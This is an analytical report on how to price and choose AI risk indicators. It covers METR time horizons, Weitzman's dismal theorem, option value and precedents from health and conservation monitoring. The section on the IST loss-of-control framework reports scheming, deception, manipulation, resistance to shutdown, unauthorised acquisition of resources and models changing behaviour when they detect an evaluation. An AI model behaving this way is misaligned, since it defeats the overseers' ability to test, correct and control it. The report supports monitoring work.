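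New questions for each round are a stronger defence against memorised answers. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had 30 experts grade five systems on ten problems in its third batch in October 2026. The best system solved nine, two more than in the previous batch, though some of that gain could have come from easier problems. New questions don't prevent saturation either, since the five systems together solved all ten. The batch still separated the leading systems from the one built on an openly available model, which solved none.

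An indicator also loses value when its link to the risk changes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google reported for real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios mean little, because they depend on converting a general index of benchmark scores into task lengths and because the companies' tasks differ from METR's. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) supports the direction of the gap by reporting OpenAI's finding that its models do worse on tasks set by employees than on METR's original ones.

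A funder could correct for a constant ratio of 33 by dividing by 33. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which is more serious because a correction based on last year's models would be wrong for this year's. Human studies can also lose their link to the risk, for example when participants refuse to work without AI. For this reason, METR has tried comparing a newer model with an older one instead.

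### What a new version does to the record

METR has replaced worn-out tasks in its time horizon measure while trying to keep the series going. Its January 2026 update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

The update changed the estimates even though the models were the same. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. An official who had promised to act when a model reached a three-hour horizon would have had to act on GPT-5 because METR had changed its tasks. The uncertainty ranges of the old and new estimates overlapped widely, so the official would have been reacting mostly to noise and the new mix of tasks.

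The horizon's doubling time since 2023 also changed, from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 days on the new ones. METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models in the original series, partly because some were no longer available. To show the trend since 2019, it had to combine old estimates for the earliest models with new estimates for the rest.

The new tasks soon stopped giving precise measurements. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. An official with a 24-hour threshold could have learned very little from that estimate. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR published an update by Kinniment and colleagues that, according to Newsroom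 America, added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones.

METR also added open-ended tasks that need human judgment to grade. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the results useful. Such tasks leave models much more room to improve, but grading them costs more, and one METR researcher expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

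A long series is valuable because trends are often more reliable than levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the time horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An official needs the trend to estimate when AI will reach a threshold, and a funder who breaks the series every year will not have it. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on several measures, but the main limitation of its analysis was a shortage of benchmarks that covered a wide enough range of models.

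The best way to protect a series is to run the old and new tests on the same models for a while. If individual models typically differ by *s* from the usual relationship between the two scores, the average difference between the tests has an error of about *s*/√*n* after *n* models, so testing four models gives half the error of testing one, and testing 16 gives a quarter. The funder should run both tests before developers withdraw the older models. Models with open weights are especially useful because the funder can keep copies and test them again years later.

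### When to drop an indicator

The money already spent on building an indicator should play no part in the decision to keep it. If a test cost $6 million to build and its readings no longer help anyone, another year of running it only adds to the loss. What matters is how much the coming year's readings will be worth, and how much the funder would lose by stopping and having to start again:

Keep the indicator for another year if *v* + *q*(*R* + *G*) > *c*

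Here *v* is the expected value of next year's readings, and *c* is the cost of producing them. If the funder drops the indicator, the probability that someone will need it again within the year is *q*. The funder would then pay a restart cost *R* and lose *G*, the value of the readings missing from the series. If an indicator's value can only decline, the funder needs to look only one year ahead, because an indicator that isn't worth keeping next year won't be worth keeping later.

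Suppose late alarms have reduced the test's value to $0.6 million a year, and it costs $1 million a year to run. Dropping it would save a net $0.4 million a year. But if the funder needed the test again within the year, restarting it would cost $1.2 million, and the gap in the series would delay the next alarm enough to make the precaution ten percentage points less effective, a loss of another $0.8 million. The funder should therefore keep the test if the chance of needing it again within the year is above 20%, since the expected loss from dropping it would then exceed the $0.4 million saved.

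The funder can lower that risk by storing the questions, software and past results properly. If this reduced the restart cost to $0.2 million, the test would be worth keeping only if the chance were above 40%. The funder could also run the test on only every third model, which would save much of the cost and continue the series, although a crossing could then go unnoticed for longer.

The value *v* should be the indicator's marginal value to all its known users, given everything else the funder pays for. A saturated test with a good successor may have no marginal value, even if it would be worth something alone. After dropping an indicator, the funder should repeat the greedy selection, because the drop changes the marginal values of the others.

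Running cost can be misleading too, because it may leave out the value of other work the staff could be doing. According to METR, measuring one model's time horizon usually takes at least one to two weeks, with about 1,000 runs followed by human checks for cheating. At two weeks each, ten models would take 20 weeks, about as long as AISI spent building Zero Energy. If the same people could build a better test in that time, *c* should include the value of the test they didn't build.

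A replacement test must be worth enough to cover the cost of building it, since that money has not yet been spent. Suppose a new test would be worth $4.6 million a year until it saturates, and would cost $6 million to build, $0.5 million to compare with the old test and $1 million a year to run. It would have to last about 22 months to break even. If it lasted only 14 months, as Tier 4 did, the funder would lose $2.3 million. If two officials who face separate hazards of this kind used the test, it would break even in less than ten months.

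The expected lifetime is therefore one of the most important numbers in the decision, and Zero Energy and Tier 4 suggest that test designers tend to overestimate it. A funder can allow for this by repeating the calculation with half the designers' estimate. Including some tasks that no current system can do may also extend a test's life. These tasks add nothing to the first year's readings, but they let the series continue when the easier ones wear out, and the funder can test old and new models on all the tasks from the start.

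## Pricing warning of events without precedent

The official in the running example starts with a prior of 10% for the hazard. Past records can support a figure like that for floods or data breaches, which have happened many times. No such record exists for an AI system that escapes its developers' control or helps somebody start a pandemic, so the prior has to come from forecasters, whose estimates can differ by a large factor.

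### How the price moves with the prior

For priors between about 3% and 20%, the test with 80% sensitivity and 10% false alarms has this value in millions of dollars:

Value of the test = 66*p* − 2

Each percentage point of prior probability therefore adds $660,000 to the test's value. The test is worth nothing below about 3%, and at a price of $1 million it breaks even at 4.5%. At that price, an official should buy the test if they think the chance is 5%, but not if they think it is 4%.

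We cannot settle a disagreement that small from experience. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten years without a disaster rule out only annual probabilities above 26%. Ruling out everything above 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without one.

If the hazard is rarer and worse, with a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion loss, the expected loss is still $10 million, but the value of the test rises from $4.6 million to about $6 million. The official still prevents 80% of the expected loss and spends far less on precautions against real hazards because they are so rare. However, only one alarm in 126 is now real. The official has to spend $20 million on each of the 125 false alarms and still respond to the next alarm, which few institutions would manage.

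The test's value also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. With the loss fixed at $10 billion, it changes like this:

| Chance of the hazard | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice without the test | Wait | Wait | Either | Take the precaution | Take the precaution |
| Value of the test | 0 | $6.0 million | $14.0 million | $7.9 million | 0 |

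The test is worthless if the true chance is ten times lower or ten times higher than 1 in 1,000, because the official should ignore the alarm in the first case and, in the second, should buy the precaution whatever the test shows.

### The heavy-tail argument

These figures assume that the official at least knows the size of the loss. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that for some catastrophes, ignorance about the worst outcomes can outweigh everything else in the calculation. The argument is mainly about climate change, but Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among a handful of other dangers it might cover. It has four premises:

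1. An extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they are, and its value grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero.
2. Nobody knows how widely outcomes can vary, so people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations.
3. Nothing they know beforehand rules out a very large spread.
4. Nothing limits how bad the outcome can be.

The second and third premises produce a fat tail, meaning that probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, but people must estimate its width from ten observations. Their predictions should then follow a wider curve called Student's *t*. The chance of a result more than five units below the centre is 1 in 3.5 million on the bell curve and about 1 in 2,700 on the wider one. More observations shrink this gap, but no finite number removes the fat tail.

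Given the other two premises, the harm then grows faster than its probability falls. In the model, people would give up an unlimited amount today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman calls this result the dismal theorem.

Weitzman does not believe that anyone should pay an infinite amount, and adds a cap. If λ is the value of preventing the catastrophe, as a multiple of present consumption, and *q* is its probability, the model gives, for a standard degree of risk aversion:

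Share of consumption worth paying = *q*λ ÷ (1 + *q*λ)

Weitzman suggests that a multiple of about 100 fits the evidence on what people pay to avoid their own deaths, and that the multiple for civilisation would be much higher. For a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, a multiple of 100 justifies paying 33% of consumption, 1,000 justifies 83%, and 10,000 justifies 98%. The cap makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on the multiple, which nobody knows how to choose.

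The same problem can arise for an official who cares only about average costs. Suppose the hazard still has a 10% chance of occurring, but would cost at least $100 million and possibly far more. The table shows the expected loss when the official ignores any damage above a cap.

| Cap on the loss | Ten times the loss is 10 times rarer | Ten times the loss is 100 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $10 million |
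| $10 billion | $56 million | $19.9 million |
| $1 trillion | $102 million | $20.0 million |
| $100 trillion | $148 million | $20.0 million |

In the right-hand column, the cap hardly matters above $10 billion, but in the middle column every hundredfold increase in the cap adds another $46 million, so the choice of cap largely determines the answer. A funder should therefore ask how fast the probability falls as losses grow before arguing about the worst case.

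### Objections to the dismal theorem

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) argues against the premise that near-zero consumption is infinitely bad. Suppose a killer asteroid has a tiny chance of hitting Earth, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Someone who accepts the premise would have to pay even if the chance were 1 in 10²⁰. Real societies accept very small chances of ruin when removing them is prohibitively expensive, so Nordhaus proposes treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

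Nordhaus also disputes the third premise. Weitzman roughly estimates a 1% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 20°C. Nordhaus derives an upper limit of about 12°C from 400,000 years of ice-core data, and a firm limit of this kind removes the infinity.

A fat tail may also not be fat enough to make the expected harm infinite. Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that falls became rarer quite quickly as their size increased. At that rate, the expected harm would be infinite only if people were about twice as averse to risk as Weitzman assumes. This evidence is reassuring about ordinary economic disasters but weaker for a global one, because when a single country collapses, it can usually trade with or borrow from others, and its people can usually flee to them. Weitzman's approach also makes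 extreme falls far more likely than Nordhaus's does, because it applies the fat tail to the logarithm of consumption rather than to consumption itself.

Finally, the theorem does not model policies. Nordhaus points out that if nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they should not affect the choice of policy, however much they add to the expected loss.

Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of this critique, Nordhaus's *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman concedes that the infinity is easy to remove, but argues that the result then depends on obscure details of how the analyst cut off the tail. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviews the dispute and finds only the objection to the first premise convincing. Millner also complicates that objection by showing that society's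 dread of catastrophe may have no limit even if every person's does, because a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total.

The third premise is harder to dispute for AI than for the climate, because AI has no record comparable to the ice cores. But the strongest objection, that no loss is infinitely bad, applies equally to both.

### Whether a tiny chance can justify any budget

Critics often object that arguments of this kind could justify spending any amount on anything. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger with no evidence threatens a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over a wallet. An institute that wants money for monitoring could similarly make a larger budget seem justified by describing a more harmful worst case.

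The charge is serious for precautions but much weaker for indicators, because an extreme worst case is a better reason to act than to measure. If a precaution prevents the whole loss, a test that informs the choice cannot be worth more than the precaution costs, because an official who is worried enough can buy the precaution without testing. A test for a $20 million precaution is therefore worth at most $20 million, even if the loss is the end of civilisation. If the expected loss were infinite, the official would buy the precaution whatever the test showed, so the test would be worth nothing.

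There are two exceptions. If the precaution is enormously expensive, as a worldwide halt to AI development would be, the limit is correspondingly high. And if the official has to choose between precautions without knowing which would work, the right information could prevent much of the loss.

Precautions against unlikely disasters can carry remote risks too. Weitzman notes that proposed solutions to climate change, such as nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), have fat tails of their own. A funder who counts the remote ways in which AI could cause a disaster should also count the remote ways in which the precaution could. The two sets of risks seldom cancel out, but counting both prevents anyone from settling the question just by imagining a larger number.

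Another reply is to ignore every probability below some cut-off. Weitzman calls such cut-offs arbitrary, since a probability being small and imprecise is no reason to treat it as exactly zero. A cut-off is also easy to manipulate. If the limit is 1 in 5,000, an analyst can make a 1-in-1,000 hazard disappear by dividing it into ten scenarios of 1 in 10,000 each.

### Waiting before an irreversible step

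Information is worth more while an official can still postpone an irreversible step. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed this idea for the environment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. If a government dams a valley and later learns that the valley was precious, it cannot restore it, but a government that waits can still build the dam later. The OECD defines this benefit of waiting, called quasi-option value, as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

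Publishing an AI model's weights is a step of this kind. Suppose publication would bring $15 million in benefits, but there is a 10% chance that it would cause a $100 million loss. Publishing today is worth $5 million on average. Waiting for the 80% and 10% test would cost $2 million of the benefits, but the developer could then publish only if the test stays silent:

| | Expected gain |
|---|---|
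| Publish today | $5.0 million |
| Wait, then publish without a test | $3.0 million |
| Wait, then publish only if there is no alarm | $8.8 million |

The test makes waiting $5.8 million more valuable, which is the quasi-option value. It improves the whole decision by only $3.8 million, because without it the developer would have published today. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes these two quantities. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) compares quasi-option value with the option value used in finance, which measures the net value of waiting. A funder who reads that a delay has a large option value should check which figure the analyst means. In this example, waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay loses less than about $6.6 million of the benefits.

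Waiting can remove options. Weitzman points out that large investments in clean energy are partly irreversible, but so are emissions. About 70% of any extra carbon dioxide is still in the air after ten years, and about 35% after a century. Postponing the publication of a model preserves the chance to learn, but a precaution that is postponed may come too late to work. An official should therefore ask which step would be harder to reverse before treating delay as the cautious choice.

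### Hazards that nobody has listed

Knowing about a hazard but not its probability is a different problem from failing to think of the hazard at all. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, describes AI loss of control as a matter of "known unknowns" in a *Q&A* about its report on the subject. People know that the risk exists but not what form it will take. An official can put a range of probabilities on such a hazard and repeat the calculation, but the calculation leaves out any hazard that nobody has listed.

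The standard formula gives an unlisted hazard a probability of zero. Measurements update the odds by multiplying them, so no result can raise that probability. Adding "something else" to the list with a probability of 1% only partly solves the problem, because nobody can say what loss it would cause, what would prevent it, or which indicator would detect it.

Quiggin (2016), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, studies what a decision-maker gains by taking every possibility into account. Quiggin's 2013 working paper includes an example with two equally likely situations. A plan made for only one of them earns 2 if that situation arises and nothing otherwise. Somebody who has thought of only one situation will choose the plan for it and earn 1 on average, while somebody who knows about both, and learns which one is coming, will always earn 2. The total gain is therefore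 1. How it divides depends on the best plan that covers both situations:

| What the best shared plan earns in either situation | Value of awareness | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

Quiggin proves that, apart from effects of scale, the value of discovering a possible hazard and the value of knowing which hazard is coming have a constant sum, so anything that raises one lowers the other. Discovering a new AI hazard is therefore worth most when a general precaution, such as secure backups or a practised emergency team, can cover it at little extra cost. Knowing which hazard is coming matters more when each one needs its own expensive response.

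However, the calculation requires a probability for every situation, including the one the decision-maker has not thought of. An outsider can make the calculation, as can the decision-maker afterwards, but the decision-maker cannot use it beforehand to price the discovery of something nobody has identified.

Unlisted hazards can also make an ordinary indicator harmful. Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, proves that information can have negative value for people who are unaware of some possibilities, because they may misinterpret what they learn. The running example can show a related danger. At a prior of 40%, the test is worth $4.4 million because the official can skip the precaution when the test gives no warning. Suppose the precaution would also have prevented a second, unlisted hazard with a 10% chance of causing a $100 million loss. The test gives no warning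 62% of the time, so skipping the precaution in those cases adds an expected loss to the public of $6.2 million. The test now does $1.8 million more harm than good, but people using the formula would still value it at $4.4 million because the formula omits the second hazard.

This is the best argument for a reserve that pays for open-ended observation, such as reading transcripts of AI conversations, investigating odd incidents, or giving testers time to explore without a checklist. The formula's structure leads it to assign such work no value, so that result is not evidence that the work is useless. The reanalysis of the laboratory trial, which uncovered the models' bad advice, is a modest example of such work being useful.

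The argument against a reserve is that the same reasoning would support one of any size, and that a funder has no way to compare it with other indicators. A discovery also has value only if it can change a decision. At a 10% prior, an official who learns of the hazard would still wait, so the discovery is worth nothing unless a test becomes available. With the $1 million test, it is worth $3.6 million. A reserve of $1 million a year would then have to find one such hazard every 3.6 years to pay for itself. A funder can set a small fixed reserve by judgment and later check how many of its findings changed a decision.

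### Choosing without an agreed prior

For hazards that people can name, break-even analysis does not need an exact probability. The funder calculates the prior at which an indicator pays for itself, then asks whether the true prior is higher. The running example's test breaks even at a prior of 3.8% if it costs $500,000, 6.1% if it costs $2 million, and 9.1% if it costs $4 million. Advisers who disagree about whether the chance is 8% or 15% may still agree that it is above 6.1%.

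For rare hazards, the funder can calculate a break-even loss instead. If the chance of the event is 1 in 1,000, the $1 million test pays for itself when the loss would be at least $3.8 billion. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the loss has to be at least $37.5 billion. The expected loss, which is the chance multiplied by the loss, is about $3.8 million in both cases, so advisers who disagree about both numbers may still agree on whether to buy the test. Once the expected loss exceeds about $85 million, the official should usually buy the precaution without testing first.

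Calculating the test's value across a range of priors shows whether a disagreement about the prior would change the decision. The $1 million test is worth buying at priors from 5% to 20%, but not at priors from 1% to 3%. If the range runs from 1% to 20%, the next question for the advisers should be whether the chance is above 4.5%, which is easier to answer than what the chance is. *A Satisficing Framework for Environmental Policy Under Model Uncertainty* (2021) argues that climate policy should use ranges because no single prior can capture uncertainty about which model is right.

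Minimax regret, the rule of picking the option with the smallest maximum regret, gives an answer even when the range includes the break-even point. In millions of dollars, the running example gives these regrets:

| Policy | Prior of 1% | Prior of 20% | Prior of 60% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10.2 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Take the precaution | 19.0 | 10.2 | 0 | 19.0 |
| Buy the $1 million test and act on an alarm | 2.3 | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

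Buying the test is no more than $3.4 million worse than the best choice in any of the scenarios considered, so it is the choice under this rule. But adding a more extreme scenario can change the answer. With a 5% chance of a $10 billion loss, relying on the test would cost $84 million more on average than taking the precaution, because the test misses one hazard in five. The precaution then has the smallest maximum regret. A funder who uses this rule should publish the list of scenarios along with the answer.

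### Climate satellites and asteroid surveys

Analysts have priced warning systems for other large dangers. *Value of Information for Climate Observing Systems* (Cooke, Wielicki and colleagues, 2014) estimates the value of CLARREO, a proposed satellite mission that would measure the climate more accurately than existing instruments. The paper assumes that society would cut emissions once it was confident that some measure of climate change had passed a critical level. Better instruments would make society confident sooner, and the earlier cuts would prevent some of the damage. The estimates range from $2 trillion to $30 trillion, depending on the details of the decision.

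The weakest assumption is that governments would respond. But at the lowest valuation, a $1 billion warning system would pay for itself even if there were only a 1 in 2,000 chance that they would respond as assumed. Weitzman's criticism also applies, because economic models usually estimate the damage from extreme warming by extending a curve fitted to mild warming.

The frequency of asteroid impacts is much better understood. Weitzman describes the odds of a large impact as "almost known" from asteroid orbits and past collisions. An impact of a size that occurs once in 100 million years has about a 2-in-a-million chance of happening in the next two centuries. A NASA team's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects to Smaller Limiting Diameters* (2003) considered how to find 90% of the potentially hazardous objects more than 140 metres across. It estimated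 that the search would take 7 to 20 years and cost between $236 million and $397 million, and concluded that the reduction in risk would be worth far more. In effect, the team assumed that finding an asteroid early would give people time to prevent the harm.

AI monitoring lacks most of the advantages of climate and asteroid monitoring. Climate scientists know the errors of their instruments and the natural variability of the climate, so they can calculate how many years a better satellite would save. Nobody has comparable figures for AI tests. Astronomers who find an asteroid can predict its path for decades, while a test result may describe a model that few people use a year later. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) also cites evidence that AI systems can change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation.

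A funder can still use the structure of the satellite study, which specifies a trigger, a response and the time that better measurement would save. But the study's estimate, which is in the trillions, doesn't indicate how much an AI indicator would be worth.

### A 5% chance of losing control

In a report for IST, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose monitoring AI with "indications and warning", a method that intelligence agencies use to detect approaching threats. They define loss of control as a state in which a system has departed from its authorised limits and its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. They distinguish indicators, behaviours that would in theory signal the danger, from indications, documented cases of those behaviours. Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, resistance to shutdown or correction, unauthorised acquisition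 of resources, skilled pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual loss of alignment after release.

A scale from 0 to 5 then summarises the evidence. At level 1, the behaviours appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator. Level 3 requires consistent patterns across different uses, and level 4 requires widespread incidents with measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

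The scale gives officials a common vocabulary, but its levels have no known likelihood ratios. All seven behaviours have already appeared in experiments, research or real use, according to the report. A behaviour that appears in most advanced models, whether or not they are about to escape control, should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk. IST's summary of *AI Loss of Control Risk* says that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist". Higher levels would be more convincing but would come later, and level 5 would be too late for most precautions. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, published later in 2026, applies the method to incidents in which AI models acted against real systems without authorisation. Such incidents are stronger evidence than laboratory behaviour, but how much stronger is still a matter of judgment.

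Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% probability of the worst case should compel decision-makers to treat loss of control as a security priority. The 5% is hypothetical, and what it justifies depends on the size of the loss and the available response. A 5% chance justifies the official's $20 million precaution only if the loss exceeds $400 million. Most people would put the worst-case loss far above that, so the argument is persuasive for cheap precautions.

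The official should not necessarily spend more on monitoring as a result. If there is a 5% chance of a $10 billion loss, the test with an 80% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate is worth nothing for deciding on the $20 million precaution, because the official should take it even if the test raises no alarm. But a stronger precaution, such as pausing a major AI project, might cost $1 billion, which would be justified only if the probability of the loss were above 10%. An alarm would raise the probability from 5% to about 30%, so the same test would be worth $265 million for that decision. An official who accepts the 5% figure should therefore take the cheap precautions now and use the monitoring budget to find out whether the expensive ones are necessary.

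## What happened where funders and regulators used these methods

Medical research funders have tried value-of-information methods on real proposals, but the results have rarely changed which studies they approve. Conservation scientists have used similar calculations to choose which animals to monitor and when to stop monitoring and act. For AI, there is a proposed framework for EU regulators and a proposed rule for funding company pilots.

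### A British pilot in health research

Health economists value a study by how much it would improve treatment decisions for all future patients, measured in money. A funder can then compare the net value of a kidney trial with that of an eye-screening trial.

*A pilot study on the use of decision theory* (Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues, 2004) tested the approach in the Health Technology Assessment programme, which commissions research for Britain's National Health Service. The pilot covered topics that the programme was considering in 2002 and 2003, including long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections. At £30,000 per year of healthy life, perfect information about the best antibiotic was worth £4.6 million across eight groups of children. Nearly half of this value, £2.24 million, was for three-year-old girls without reflux, a condition in which urine flows back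 towards the kidneys. One-year-old boys with reflux accounted for only £173,000.

The team advised that a new trial might be worthwhile for girls without reflux, and that it should compare at least the two leading antibiotics directly and follow the children for more than six months. The calculation was therefore useful for designing a study as well as for deciding whether to fund one.

The programme's advisers were less impressed. Six of the ten members of the screening panel gave the analysis the lowest possible score for its contribution to their decision, and nobody gave it more than 3 out of 5. That panel did change one decision, but senior staff thought this might have been because of a careful second look at the research question.

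### Nine proposals for cancer trials

Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, ran a similar experiment at SWOG, a large American network for cancer trials. Its executive committee scores proposals from 1 (best) to 5 and sends the best ones to the National Cancer Institute for possible funding. The committee scored nine proposals before and after seeing an estimate of each one's value:

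| Proposed trial | Estimated value | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer of unknown origin | $16.4 billion | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Bladder | $2.4 billion | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Breast, 276 patients | $2.4 billion | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| Pancreatic | $0.7 billion | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Breast, 60 patients | −$0.03 billion | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Breast, 1,000 patients | −$0.07 billion | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| Gastric | −$1.1 billion | 2.50 | 3.40 |
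| Colorectal, 86 patients | −$1.1 billion | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| Colorectal, 102 patients | −$2.1 billion | 3.00 | 4.00 |

Eight scores changed, but no proposal moved between approval and rejection. The most valuable proposal kept the worst score, and the least valuable one fell to the same score. Six of the eight changes matched the sign of the estimate, but this is weak evidence that the estimates influenced the committee, because seven of the changes were for the worse and marking down all eight proposals would have matched the sign five times. The order of the proposals changed, so a committee with money for only a few might have chosen differently.

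A decision-maker can ignore information, so its value should not normally be negative. Here the negative figures came mostly from expensive drugs. If a year of healthy life is valued at $150,000, treating patients would cost more than the health they gained was worth. Researchers complained that they had no control over drug prices, and the team added a second estimate that left out treatment costs. By that estimate, all nine trials were worth at least $130 million.

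At the end, 42% of the committee members who answered a survey supported adding the estimates to the review process, 41% were neutral and 17% were opposed. *Using value of information analysis to prioritise health research* (Claxton and Sculpher, 2006) reviews the British pilot and a second one for NICE, which advises the health service on treatments. According to Carlson and colleagues, the committees in those pilots found the results "interesting and potentially useful", but the results did not change their decisions.

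### How often health researchers use the methods

*Use of Value of Information in UK Health Technology Assessments* (Mohiuddin, Fenwick and Payne, 2015) found value-of-information calculations in 25 of 512 British reports published between 2004 and 2013. Only four of the 25 valued a specific study, while most of the others calculated the value of perfect information. In the Netherlands, where the method also has little influence on decisions, *Use of Value of Information in Healthcare Decision Making* (Bindels, Ramaekers and colleagues, 2015) concluded that analysts need an agreed price for health gains and guidelines on when to do the calculation, and that everyone involved needs to know how funders will use the result.

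Analysts tend to recommend more research. *Interpretation of the Expected Value of Perfect Information and Research Recommendations* (Thorn, Coast and Andronis, 2015) reviewed 86 health studies, of which 66 favoured further research and 13 advised against it. Only seven estimated the value of an actual study. The rest relied on the value of perfect information, which is an upper limit on that value. One team recommended research when perfect information was worth £10.7 million, while another advised against it at £10.76 million. Either could have been right, since the trial costs mentioned in the 86 studies ranged from about £172,000 to £17.5 million.

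Trial Forge, a project to make clinical trials more efficient, recently adopted value-of-information analysis, partly because its older criteria rarely led to a recommendation to stop research. In *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2*, Gkekas, Parker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 53 ways of recruiting participants and 51 ways of keeping them. They estimate that telephone reminders would bring in 342 more participants per 1,000 and that further research on the reminders has no value, so trial teams should use them and study something else. Research on rewriting the information given to participants, however, could be worth about 11 extra participants per 1,000.

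The zero for telephone reminders is stated with a little too much certainty. It rests on two studies, and the calculation considers only effects inside their 95% confidence interval, all of which are beneficial. The guidance also recommends more research on any method whose research value is above the median for its type, so up to half of the methods will qualify even if none of the research is worth its cost. An AI funder that dropped the bottom half of its indicators every year would make the opposite mistake and eventually drop good ones.

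### Monitoring animals or protecting them

According to the Applied Ecologists blog's *Editor’s Choice 55:5* (2018), monitoring often takes 10% or more of conservation budgets in developed countries, money that could otherwise pay for protection. Bennett (2018) accounts for monitoring costs and extends value-of-information theory to agencies that must decide, for many sites or species at once, whether to monitor before acting.

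An invented example shows why this cost matters. An agency has $1 million to protect a rare frog. Protecting a site costs $100,000, there are plenty of candidate sites, and 60% of them have frogs. The agency can protect ten sites without looking, or survey sites first and protect only those with frogs:

| Cost of surveying a site | Sites with frogs that the agency protects |
|---|---|
| No survey | 6.0 |
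| $20,000 | 7.5 |
| $40,000 | 6.0 |
| $60,000 | 5.0 |

Protecting a site immediately is better than surveying it first when the survey costs more than $40,000, even if the survey is never wrong. This limit is the share of sites without frogs multiplied by the cost of protecting a site. If 90% of the sites had frogs, the limit would fall to $10,000. An AI institute could face a similar choice between testing many small developers' security and paying to improve it without testing first.

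Monitoring is also worth little when one action is clearly best. In *How much is new information worth?*, Maxwell, Rhodes and colleagues (2015) studied ways to help a koala population and found that information was worth up to forty times more when the possible actions had similar cost-efficiency, so that managers couldn't tell which was best. A funder could look first for AI decisions on which officials are close to undecided, as the official in the running example is at a prior of 20%.

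Other studies address which species to monitor. *Making better monitoring decisions through wise selection of indicator species* (Wilson Conservation Ecology, 2010) compares ways of choosing an indicator species in Australia. The most cost-effective choice was the western brushtail possum. A simpler scoring method gave the same result once it included monitoring costs, though the paper makes further comparisons before judging the methods.

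*Accounting for complementarity to maximize monitoring power* describes a method for choosing a set of species to monitor, where data on each species also gives managers information about the others. In a programme to protect 14 Australian mammals from invasive predators, monitoring the chosen set detected the effects of management better than monitoring the existing set, and it cost less.

Some rankings of monitoring priorities don't consider whether the results would change a decision. Australia lists about 1,900 threatened species, and NESP Threatened Species' *A prioritisation of threatened species monitoring in Australia* picks a top 30 based on extinction risk, cost, and how well each species represents others. A species can do well on all three criteria even if its managers would do the same thing whatever the monitoring showed.

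### Proportionality in EU law

EU law requires regulators to act proportionately, and Mougan and colleagues work out what this means when a regulator requires a developer to evaluate an AI model. The evaluation has to pass three tests:

1. It is suitable if it provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. The paper asks whether it is realistic and rigorous, registers changes in performance, and is closely tied to the risk.
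2. It is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes the cost of building and running the evaluation and any interference with the developer's business.
3. It is balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit. This depends partly on how risky the model seems and how large the developer is.

On a graph of burden against effectiveness, the necessary evaluations form a frontier along which a regulator can get more information only by imposing a larger burden. HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym, the three cyber tests compared earlier, all have versions on this frontier. CyberGym, for example, appears to cost the most but also gives the most statistically reliable results. The necessity test therefore eliminates none of them, and the regulator has to choose among them by balancing burden against effectiveness.

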